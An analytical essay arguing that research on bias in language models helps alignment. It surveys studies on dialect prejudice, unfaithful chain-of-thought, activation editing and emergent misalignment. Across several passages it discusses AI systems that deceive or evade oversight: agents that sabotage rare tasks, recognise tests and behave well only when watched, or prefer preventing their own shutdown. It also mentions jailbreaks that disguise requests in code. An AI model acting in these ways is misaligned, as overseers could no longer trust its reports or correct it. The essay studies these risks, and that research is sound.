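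A defender of the premise can point out that people found and reduced the bias in the health algorithm, but the study's first records date from 2013 and its results came out in 2019. Some patients may have died because of unfair risk scores in that time. Society can still survive six years of such scores, while it might not survive six years of an AI system that is out of control, so the two failures do differ in how long people have to notice them.

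Loss of control, like bias, can be visible only across many cases, so the evidence for the two differs less than it first appears. Imagine an AI agent that sabotages one programming task in 5,000. Someone who read its work one task at a time would probably never notice, and a single bad result would look like an ordinary bug. To detect the sabotage, people would have to compare thousands of tasks and know what to compare, a problem bias researchers have worked on for years.

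### Whether better models are less biased

The third premise is that bias will go away as models improve, because smarter models will understand racism better and people can simply tell them not to be biased. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) lists this among several "dubious intuitive arguments".

To test this and similar claims, they gave each of up to 26 chat models a single capability score based on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then calculated how closely that score correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Higher benchmark results always meant a safer model, so a strong positive correlation means that more capable models do better, and a negative one means that they do worse.

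| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotypes where the text doesn't give the answer | −37.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Common American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Decisions about loans, transplants and scholarships | 33.2% |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Understanding the text | 76.8% |
| Winogender | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 75.6% |
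| MT-Bench | How good the model's answers are in conversation | 78.7% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues treat a correlation with capability below 40% as low, so the three main bias benchmarks don't support the idea that bias disappears as models get smarter. The two bias benchmarks with high correlations mostly measure reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results on the clear BBQ questions as a measure of safety. A company that does this can announce progress on bias when its model has only become better at reading.

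These correlations are rough because they come from so few models. A correlation of 33% across 26 models is compatible with a true value from about −6% to 64%. The study shows that the premise lacks support, but it can't rule out that capability helps moderately.

The MT-Bench result is awkward for alignment researchers because MT-Bench is a common test of whether a model's answers match what people prefer, and developers often describe such results as alignment. If we could ignore a problem because better models will fix it, we would have more reason to ignore this kind of alignment than to ignore bias. Alignment researchers can fairly answer that they were never worried about whether models please people in conversation. Sycophancy, which is closer to their concerns, got worse as models became more capable.

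Those models are now old. Hirota and colleagues studied later ones, though none that OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2026, and scored bias from 0 (none) to 100. The models in the InternVL3 family differ mainly in size, measured here in billions of parameters.

| Model | Gender bias in stories | Gender gap in exam results |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 8 billion | 40.29 | 1.89 |
| InternVL3, 14 billion | 37.57 | 1.63 |
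| InternVL3, 38 billion | 41.73 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 26.29 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 14.53 | 0.50 |

The researchers attached users' photos to multiple-choice exam questions and compared the model's accuracy for men and women. The accuracy gap was smaller in the larger InternVL3 models, as the premise predicts. But some of that reduction is nearly automatic, because a model that answers nearly every question correctly for both groups has little room for a gap. In stories, which have no correct answer, the largest InternVL3 model was slightly more biased than the smallest.

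GPT-5 was much less biased than GPT-4o on both measures. OpenAI changed many things between the two models, though, so greater capability may not be the reason. In Anthropic's models, by contrast, gender bias in stories rose from 14.33 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 21.57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Whether bias appears to grow with model size also depends on how researchers test for it. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports how gender, racial and religious bias varied with the number of parameters on five tests. Bias rose significantly with size in 9 of the 15 comparisons when models had to choose between groups, but in only one when they judged each group separately.

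The same paper contains some evidence that newer models are less biased. When the researchers told models to choose between groups at random, which should bring the bias score to zero, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 34.7 on one test. A Qwen3.6 model of about the same size scored −5.2. Size can't explain the improvement, so the developers must have changed something else.

Developers also can't assume that better training tools will fix bias. Many companies train chatbots with a reward model, a separate model that scores possible answers. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares 24 of these reward models. Their rank on a standard benchmark had almost no correlation with the size of their gender bias (−0.09) or with how well they avoided stereotypes (0.14).

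The most recent result comes from *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how language models respond to requests that would shift power. Capability had no detectable relation to bias about nationality across 24 models, or to bias about language across 22. The only bias that grew with capability was a tendency to refuse requests from AI agents that the model would grant to humans, and many alignment researchers would probably welcome that tendency.

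All of this fits the health algorithm, where better prediction could not fix a badly chosen target. Extra information can even make matters worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) discusses algorithms that predict arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose the residents of one neighbourhood commit slightly fewer crimes than similar people elsewhere but are arrested more often because police patrol the area heavily. If a developer adds people's addresses to the data, the algorithm will predict arrests more accurately but crimes less accurately.

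### What commercial pressure fixes

Companies do have a motive to reduce the bias that customers notice. Hirota and colleagues found less bias in commercial models than in open-source ones, and suggest that companies' continuous monitoring and improvement may be a reason. This is the best support for the premise. But if bias falls because companies keep measuring it, the work of inventing those measurements is part of the reason, and it makes little sense to dismiss that work on the grounds that the market will handle the problem.

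Commercial pressure helped the hospital's patients much less. One purpose of the programme was to save money, so a cost target suited the health systems that bought the algorithm. Patients who missed out didn't know they had a score and couldn't complain about it.

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that the same incentives distort alignment research at AI companies. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the company trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The essay argues that this creates a chatbot that "sounds good" but may leave its stereotypes intact. Its author asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. One named her Mei Ling and the other Mei Chen, and both described her as shy, studious and diligent. Two answers prove very little, but the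 thousands of stories that Hirota and colleagues collected show the same kind of problem in models that give very polite answers.

### Alexander's argument from offensive chatbots

In 2022, Scott Alexander argued that AI companies couldn't control their systems, citing ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just released. OpenAI badly wanted a chatbot that journalists couldn't trick into saying it loved racism. It employed very smart people, who used the best alignment method they knew, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Users still got around the restrictions, sometimes by writing a request in a simple code or in baby talk.

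This argument depends only on OpenAI having cared, tried hard and failed, so even people who don't care about offensive chatbots can accept it. Alexander also pointed out that such training may never eliminate failures entirely. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to stop a story-writing model from describing violence, and needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve the failure rate. If every halving takes another 6,000, the rate never reaches zero. Occasional failures are tolerable in a chatbot, but not in a system where a single failure could be a disaster.

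There are two good objections. First, ChatGPT may have failed because it was a weak model that could not reliably tell a disguised request from an innocent one. A more capable model might recognise the trick. Second, OpenAI may not have tried as hard as Alexander thought. It had warned users that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions, most of the forbidden information was easy to find with a search engine, and the company had more urgent work to do. By releasing ChatGPT with a known fault, OpenAI showed that it was willing to tolerate the fault, but it may still have been able to fix it.

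If the objections are right, such failures should have become rarer as models improved and companies tried harder. That is roughly what happened for direct questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100% of the prompts on the four older bias tests. But those prompts weren't designed to get past a model's restrictions, so the refusal rates don't show how the model would have responded to a user determined to do so.

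The same model still gave male and female users different stories. Its developers had trained it not to answer the embarrassing question, but the stereotype continued to affect what it wrote. This supports a weaker version of Alexander's argument, that companies can control the behaviour they test for much more easily than the behaviour they don't. It isn't evidence that a model would resist its developers, because nothing suggests that these models were hiding anything.

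Alexander expected OpenAI to solve its public relations problem. He was more worried about later systems smart enough to behave well while people were watching and pursue other goals afterwards.

### A system that recognises the test

This worry underlies the fourth premise and is the strongest reason to think bias research won't help. The people who repaired the health algorithm looked for a difference between groups, traced it to the target the model was trained to predict, chose a better target, and tested the new model on patients held out of its training. They never had to ask whether the model was detecting the test and changing its behavior to pass.

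In the lending audit with 1,560 applicants from each group, a fair model will pass 95% of the time, while a model with the five-point gap will pass only 20% of the time. An auditor who initially thought the two equally likely can therefore lower their estimate of the chance of bias from 50% to about 17% after a pass (0.20 / 1.15). But an AI agent that recognises every test and behaves perfectly in it would pass exactly as often as an honest agent. A pass therefore wouldn't change the auditor's estimate of whether the agent is honest, and neither would more tests of the same kind.

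Correction may fail for the same reason. If developers catch such an agent in one lie and train it not to lie in that situation, they may remove its dishonest aim or only teach it which lies get caught. Both outcomes would look the same in the next test. A hiring model that favours men because it was trained on past decisions that favoured them has no aim to protect, so its developers don't face this ambiguity in the same form.

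Very capable systems are also hard to supervise, even if they hide nothing. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes OpenAI's 2023 admission that its alignment techniques depended on human supervision and that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Checking a hiring model requires knowing what a qualified applicant looks like, which is already hard. Someone checking a superintelligent system's plan for a power grid might not understand the plan at all.

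The premise is still too strong if it means that no method from bias research could work on a deceptive system. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with diagnoses and blood tests, which the algorithm could not alter. The same kind of check can expose deception. An agent that manages a company's accounts may write reassuring reports, but the bank's records will show where the money went. The check fails if the agent can change the records, or if it behaves perfectly until it is too powerful to stop, because there would be no theft to find before then.

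Hirota and colleagues' method might also help researchers who suspect deception. They changed the user's photo, kept the request the same and looked for a difference in the answers. Researchers could likewise keep a task the same and change only the signs that someone is watching. If the agent behaves worse when it seems to be alone, its good behavior depends at least partly on seeming to be watched. This test would also miss a deceptive agent that assumes it is always being watched.

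The fourth premise is therefore correct about a system that conceals its aims perfectly and waits as long as it has to, but it is much less convincing about systems that conceal things badly or only sometimes. Biased models have helped researchers study imperfect concealment, because some stay biased after safety training has removed the obvious signs, and some leave a person's race or sex out of their written reasoning even when it affected the answer.

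## What experiments on biased models show about misalignment

Experiments on biased models are evidence against the claim that bias research contributes nothing to preventing catastrophic misalignment if they help explain how a dangerous model might get through training and testing. In some of these experiments, researchers set out to study discrimination and found something that may apply to worse failures. In others, they chose bias because it is easy to measure, and another topic might have worked just as well, so those experiments are weaker evidence.

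### The same sentence in two dialects

Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice by playing people recordings in two dialects and asking what the speakers are like. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method for language models. It used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

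The researchers wrote each tweet in both African American English and Standard American English. They put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" is more probable after the African American English version, the model associates laziness with the dialect, since both versions mean the same thing and neither mentions race.

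The researchers tested 12 versions of five models. The study's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, lists the five adjectives that OpenAI's models associated most strongly with African Americans when the prompt named them, and the five they associated most strongly with the dialect when the prompt didn't name African Americans.

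| Model | Prompt names African Americans | Prompt contains only the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no human feedback training | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5, human feedback training | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4, human feedback training | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

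Dialect also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. No court would hold such a trial, so we can't infer from these figures how a real legal system would perform.

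Human feedback training clearly helped when prompts named African Americans. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models chose rose from close to zero in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When prompts used only African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which could easily be chance. Larger models were better at processing the dialect and showed less prejudice when the prompt named the group, but more when they saw only the dialect.

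In the published paper, Hofmann and colleagues explain that common datasets for human feedback training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The training changed only the behavior it covered. This is a simpler explanation than the one in their preprint, which says that human feedback teaches models to "mask their racist attitudes". That wording suggests that a model knows about its prejudice and hides it, which nothing in the experiment shows. Reward models may add to the problem, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which they often scored African American texts unfairly low.

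An alignment researcher should find this worrying even though no model was scheming. A developer who tested GPT-4 only with prompts that named African Americans would have concluded that the training had removed the prejudice. Similarly, a company might train an agent until it always says it would accept being shut down, and still not know what the agent would do if a shutdown interrupted its task.

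GPT-4 is an old model, and the evidence from later ones is more mixed. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a model they call GPT-4.0-mini to rate dialect and standard versions of the same tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three rated the standard versions as more articulate, by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, a moderate difference. When the models saw both versions together, as they might when ranking job applicants, the gaps between DeepSeek-V3's ratings of the two versions grew by about half on average.

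Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often widened the side-by-side gaps. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier study, where models responded more favorably when the prompt was explicit. But the results could both be right, because the earlier prompts named African Americans, while these named only a dialect. Developers may have trained their models not to insult a group without training them to respect how its members write.

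Their attempt to remove the bias is more useful to alignment researchers, because training directly against a known fault did not reliably fix it in a slightly different situation. They trained LLaMA-3.1-8B to give the African American version of each tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, as it had in training, the gap between the two versions shrank on half the traits. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank on four traits and grew on eight, though most of these changes were small.

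The newest study, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026), makes the prejudice look smaller. It asked ten models that anyone can download to judge people as tenants, neighbours and roommates. The average score implies that negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after African American English. But when the researchers replaced the dialects with a trivial difference, such as liking red or blue, the effects were only modestly smaller. The dialect also made both "dirty" and "clean" more probable for roommates, whereas a consistent stereotype would raise one and lower the other. Some of the effect may therefore come from the models' difficulty with unfamiliar text. Later models still show dialect prejudice, but its size depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

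### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some researchers hope to catch a dangerous model by reading it. That works only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it includes what drove the answer. Some of the first evidence that it may not be faithful came from questions about social stereotypes.

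In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues took ambiguous questions from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark, and added weak evidence that could point to either of two people. A model that chose by stereotype could then cite the evidence as its reason. This version has 2,592 questions, according to *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026). Turpin and colleagues found that models could indeed produce explanations that masked social bias, as Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) recount in *Walk the Talk?*

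Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and described each one's strengths. Over 100 trials, the model picked the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, the model picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never sex.

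They also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 of Turpin's questions. For each detail in a question, they measured how much changing or removing it altered the answers, and how often the explanations mentioned it. The correlation between the two was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few questions, these estimates are too uncertain to show that the newer models' explanations were less faithful.

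In one question, Matton and colleagues asked the models which of two men helping at a bake sale, one rich and one low-income, was incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that they couldn't tell, and the two GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as their reason. But when the researchers removed the details about the men's wealth, those two models often picked the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of income had apparently triggered their safety training. So a model's explanation can also be wrong about why it behaved well, which makes it harder to predict when the good behavior will stop.

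These models are also out of date, but researchers have found the same omission in later ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in signs of race or sex. Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate almost eliminated the gaps between groups. Karvonen and Marks got the same result with simple prompts, then added the kind of detail a real employer would include, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page.

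The gaps came back, even though the prompts still told the models not to discriminate. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every gap favoured black candidates over white ones or women over men.

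Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for any mention of race or sex and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was specially trained to reason, in a test where it chose black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. On 63 résumés, its decision changed when the candidate's race or sex was changed, but its reasoning never acknowledged either. A few of these decisions may have changed only because any small edit can tip a borderline case, but that wouldn't produce a gap that consistently favours the same groups.

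Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test. A language model reads 30 applications, suggests characteristics that might affect a decision, and writes pairs of applications that differ in only one of them. The researchers report an unmentioned bias if the characteristic changes the tested model's decisions but that model rarely cites it. They tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions.

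Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one applicant because of debt but approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debt. Overall, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Most of the biases in the study were between 1.5 and 6 percentage points.

To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues ran 40 tests in which they told a model to follow a particular bias and not mention it in its reasoning, and the method detected the bias in 34. Alignment researchers could test their own tools in a similar way, by giving a model a hidden aim and checking whether the tools find it. But the method finds only biases that a language model suggests, and a planted bias may be easier to guess than one that nobody expected.

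"Unmentioned" is also a little too strong, because Arcuschin and colleagues use the label even when the reasoning mentions the characteristic in up to 30% of the changed decisions. They also count dismissing a characteristic as mentioning it. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' race or sex, for example calling demographics "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If race changed its decision anyway, the method would not report an unmentioned bias, though the reasoning would be more misleading than if it hadn't mentioned race. Grok's small number of unmentioned biases therefore doesn't show that its reasoning was more honest.

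An alignment researcher could object that hiring is too easy a task for us to learn much from. A model can judge a résumé without writing anything down first, so its written reasoning may be only a plausible justification for a decision it would have made anyway. A model planning to break into a computer system might have to work through many difficult steps in writing, where someone could read them. Karvonen and Marks accept that chains of thought may be more faithful on harder tasks.

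This is a good objection, but it applies only to the parts of a plan that the model has to write down. An agent could explain how to fix a server without saying why it chose the fix that also gave it more access. Arcuschin and colleagues make the same point, that reasoning can be necessary for a task without containing everything that influenced the answer. Training models to reason may not help much. In tests on loans, a model trained for reasoning had as many unmentioned biases as a related model without that training.

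The hiring results show that people who rely on a model's written reasoning can miss that race changes one decision in ten, though the results don't establish that any model left race out on purpose.

### Bias in both directions

Anyone who expected language models simply to copy old prejudices would have predicted the dialect results but not the hiring results.

| Study | What the model could see | Whom it favoured |
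|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Dialect | Writers of standard English |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Dialect, sometimes with a label | Writers of standard English |
| Karvonen and Marks | Names, pronouns or colleges | Black and female candidates |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Names, pronouns or stated group | Female and minority applicants |

The pattern in the last row was consistent. Arcuschin and colleagues list 22 unmentioned gender biases across six models, all in favour of women, and 21 racial or ethnic ones, all in favour of minorities. Some of these 43 results overlap because they come from slightly different tests of the same bias. The researchers also warn that the edited applications might differ in unintended ways, which could affect the apparent direction of the biases.

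GPT-3.5's preference for female nurses fits a stereotype, but the gaps in the two hiring studies don't. Karvonen and Marks used information technology résumés, and Arcuschin and colleagues used a software engineering job, where the stereotype favours men. Developers may have trained their models so strongly against old prejudices that the models now have the opposite bias. This explanation fits the results, but neither team tested it. Karvonen and Marks did check whether Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, which remained after they removed it.

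Researchers could test the overcorrection theory by giving the same résumés to a model before and after its human feedback training. If the gap appeared only afterwards, it would be a clear case of training against one fault and creating another. This would interest alignment researchers more than prejudice copied from the internet, because they worry that training against deception could also create a new fault.

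One model can also have both kinds of bias. Gemma 3 12B approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3.3 points more often, and in university admissions it gave applicants described as belonging to a minority a 4.9-point advantage. An audit that looked only for discrimination against minorities, or only for discrimination in their favour, would miss one of these biases.

### Changing a model from the inside

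Since instructions not to discriminate had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to change how models process race and sex. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for text about black people and for text about white people, which gave them a direction that roughly corresponds to race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

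They then edited the activations while the model read each résumé. If *v* is an activation, *u* is the race direction (with length 1) and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edited activation is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose text about white people averages 4 along this direction and text about black people averages 2. The edit sets every résumé's value to the midpoint, 3. The rest of the activation stays the same, so the model can still use the applicant's experience.

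The edit worked much better than the instructions. In the four edited models, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was membership of an alumni group at a historically black college, even though the researchers had found the directions using unrelated, made-up examples. On a general knowledge test, three models lost about 1 point or less, while Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7.

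If developers could find a direction for deception, they might be able to remove deception in the same way. Karvonen and Marks could easily collect text about black and white people and check the result by swapping names, but nobody has a collection of cases labelled by whether a capable model was secretly working against its developers. Researchers can ask a model to pretend to deceive, but the direction they find from those examples might differ from the direction for real deception.

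*Sparse Feature Circuits*, an earlier paper by Marks and other colleagues, addresses part of this difficulty. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed using gender alone. The researchers then split the model's internal activity into features that people could interpret, and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. This made the classifier better at recognising professions in biographies where gender did not predict them.

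They made this correction without biographies of male nurses. That matters for alignment because someone who could read a model's features might be able to tell an honest agent from one that behaves well only because it recognises every test. But gender is a familiar concept with obvious words attached to it, and the features involved in deception might be harder to recognise.

Bias research probably also helped to inspire these methods. Karvonen and Marks link their edit to earlier attempts to erase race and sex from models' representations. In between, other researchers used similar edits to make models more honest or to stop them refusing requests. The technique seems to have moved back and forth between the two fields, though this link doesn't prove that one group learned from the other.

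### How many American lives equal one Pakistani life

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested whether language models have a whole system of values, whereas a hiring test reveals one preference at a time. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and gave each outcome a score, called a utility, that is higher the more a model prefers it. Some outcomes were numbers of lives in different countries. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

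To turn such preferences into exchange rates, they fitted a logarithmic curve for each country, in which the utility of *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*. Here *a* measures how steeply utility rises with the number of lives, and *b* measures how much the model favours the country. If two countries have the same *a*, one life in the favoured country has the same utility as exp(*d*/*a*) lives in the other, where *d* is the difference in *b*.

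Suppose *d* is 0.7. If *a* is 1, one life in the favoured country is worth about 2 in the other. If *a* is 0.2, it is worth about 33. The model favours the country by the same amount (*d*) in both cases, but in the second it gives less weight to the number of lives (*a*). An extreme exchange rate may therefore result mainly from a model giving too little weight to the number of lives, as many people do when they give to charity.

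*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context, and asks whether the exchange rates are unstable too. If they are, "GPT-4o values Pakistani lives more" is too general a claim, and it would need to specify what job the model was doing and what question it was answering.

Unstable preferences would be only partly reassuring. A model whose preferences change from one task to the next is less likely to pursue a single hidden goal across all of them, but developers could learn little about its behavior in one task by testing it in another.

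Researchers can use the same method to study preferences about outcomes closer to loss of control. The outcomes in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* include the model preventing its own shutdown and stopping people from editing its values. These are answers to hypothetical questions, though, and a model that says it prefers to keep running might still shut down when told to. *Utility Engineering* takes the idea of exchange rates from economics and cites research on bias and fairness as related work, so bias was an example for the paper rather than the source of its method.

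### Whether one kind of bad training spreads

A narrow fault would matter much more if training a model to have it made the model worse in general. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found this happening with a fault other than bias. They fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code without mentioning that it was insecure. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models then also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code.

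Models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code didn't do this, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. So the code alone can't explain the change. It seems to matter that the training examples show an assistant harming a user who hadn't asked for insecure code.

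Others have since produced emergent misalignment in many ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in models trained on bad advice in several subjects, but not in those trained on good advice in the same subjects. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models with different early training, including one that had seen extra examples of well-behaved AI, and found all four susceptible.

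A model that had learned to reject qualified black applicants might go wrong in the same way. Like bad advice, such decisions harm people who did nothing to deserve it. If learning to discriminate also made a model deceptive, bias in training data would be a direct concern for alignment, and companies that fine-tune models on old hiring records could make them dangerous by accident.

None of these experiments trained a model to discriminate and then tested it for deception, so they don't show whether one leads to the other. One result suggests that training on ordinary records may be fairly safe. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that data written by people, as opposed to data made for the experiment, caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model might also learn a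 narrow rule from biased records, such as preferring applicants from certain schools, without learning anything about harming people.

Researchers could test without much difficulty whether training a model to discriminate makes it misaligned in other ways. They could fine-tune one copy of a model on loan decisions that openly reject black applicants, and another on equally strict decisions that depend only on income. They could train a third on the same biased decisions, labelled as examples for a course on discrimination. If only the first copy began lying to users or resisting shutdown, the training to discriminate would probably be the cause.

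The test results would depend on the prompts used. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that emergent misalignment spreads more to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts on the same subject, so someone who asked the biased model only about race and lending might miss the worst effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the results also depend on who or what judges the answers, and that a model damaged by fine-tuning can look misaligned when it has only become less capable.

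In the opposite direction, harmless training can lead to discrimination. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that were appropriate in their own setting, then tested them in settings where the same behavior was inappropriate. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. A developer who checked each training example individually would not have caught the problem.

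Internal edits like the one used for hiring also help here, but less. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* pushed the misaligned Llama model's activations toward honesty, using two variants of the method. The model's score on an honesty test rose from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, both higher than before the training that made it misaligned. But its rate of misaligned answers fell only by about half, to 24.2% and 20.8%.

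### What bias research supplied

The dialect study depended most on research into discrimination. Someone who cared only about AI takeover would have had little reason to translate 2,019 tweets or learn which stereotypes to look for. Alignment researchers already suspected that training might fix only the behavior it covers, since people kept getting around chatbots' restrictions. Hofmann and colleagues added a controlled measurement of this limitation in models whose developers had tried to prevent racism.

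Researchers studying unfaithful reasoning used bias mainly as a convenient test, and they could have discovered the problem without asking about race or sex. Turpin and colleagues also found that models tended to agree with users' suggestions and left this out of their explanations. Matton and colleagues found a similar problem with questions from medical licensing exams. In one question, a patient's mental state affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than any other detail, but the model's explanations never mentioned it.

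Bias is convenient to study because researchers know what a fair model would do before they run the test. Changing the name on a résumé, for example, should not change whether the applicant gets an interview. Economists tested human employers this way in 2003, sending out résumés that differed only in whether the name sounded black or white, and Karvonen and Marks build on those studies. Researchers studying a deceptive agent would find it much harder to identify a change that should not affect its behavior.

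Bias research played no part in the discovery of emergent misalignment. The discovery does support the LessWrong commenter who compared biased models to programs that cheat at video games, but only in the general sense that small faults can be worth studying.

It is too strong to say that work on bias contributes nothing to alignment, because research is ordinarily judged by whether it improves methods for finding hidden faults, and experiments on biased models have done that. A defender of the irrelevance claim could argue that alignment researchers would have learned the same things anyway, which may well be true of unfaithful reasoning. The defender could also argue that none of these experiments has prevented a catastrophe, but nobody can show that any alignment experiment has, so this standard would make most alignment research irrelevant too.

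Some organisations that support alignment research evidently agree. A grant from Coefficient Giving to Karvonen supported the hiring study. MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers, supported Arcuschin and Chanin, and one of their co-authors had a grant from OpenAI's fund for controlling superhuman AI.

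## The fear that bias work damages alignment's reputation

An alignment researcher can accept that experiments on biased models are useful and still want colleagues to avoid them, out of worry about what the public will think alignment means. AI companies use alignment methods to stop their chatbots from giving offence, and many users find the results preachy or evasive. If those users learn to call this "alignment", they may reject everything with that name, including the work meant to keep AI under human control, and researchers would then need a new word for the control problem.

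This fear is a prediction about public opinion. It is a reason to avoid bias research only if avoiding the research would prevent the predicted backlash, and Paul Christiano, who made the best-known version of this prediction, never claimed that it would.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano published his warning in December 2022, when ChatGPT was new. He used "alignment" in his narrow sense, to mean only the technical problem. He wrote that people could care about this problem for many reasons, but his main one was that without a solution, AI was reasonably likely to cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction. He put the total risk at 10–20%, "high enough to obsess over".

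He thought present systems were relevant to alignment. They couldn't take over the world, but they often did things their designers didn't want, so researchers could test alignment methods on them. He especially wanted to train systems to be honest, because honesty will matter more, and be harder to achieve, once people can no longer check what a system tells them.

Christiano worried about how companies might use these methods. If they held up extremely cautious chatbots as the great successes of alignment, frustrated users might conclude that alignment just meant making AI inoffensive. He thought developers, customers and legislators should decide whether a chatbot writes sexual material or gives its opinion on politics, and that different companies could decide differently. As an alignment researcher, he took no side. The only decision he wanted to influence was whether companies deploy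 systems with a significant risk of killing everyone, and he thought it would be very bad if a vague confusion between alignment and company policy made that harder.

Christiano's argument is not a reason to avoid studying bias, because he was writing about products and about the word "alignment". The audit of the hospital algorithm, for instance, was research on bias that didn't change how any chatbot talks to its users.

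Some of Christiano's readers thought the confusion had already begun. One complained that alignment had turned into forcing AI to express the correct politics, and asked whether anyone still cared about extinction. Christiano replied that most people working on alignment did, and that even in ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger concern than political correctness. Another reader said users were angry after Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0. This reader knew of someone who had bought an expensive machine to train models independently. If many people did that, a backlash could spread models that nobody had tried to make safe, but one purchase and a rumour of a second are weak evidence that many will.

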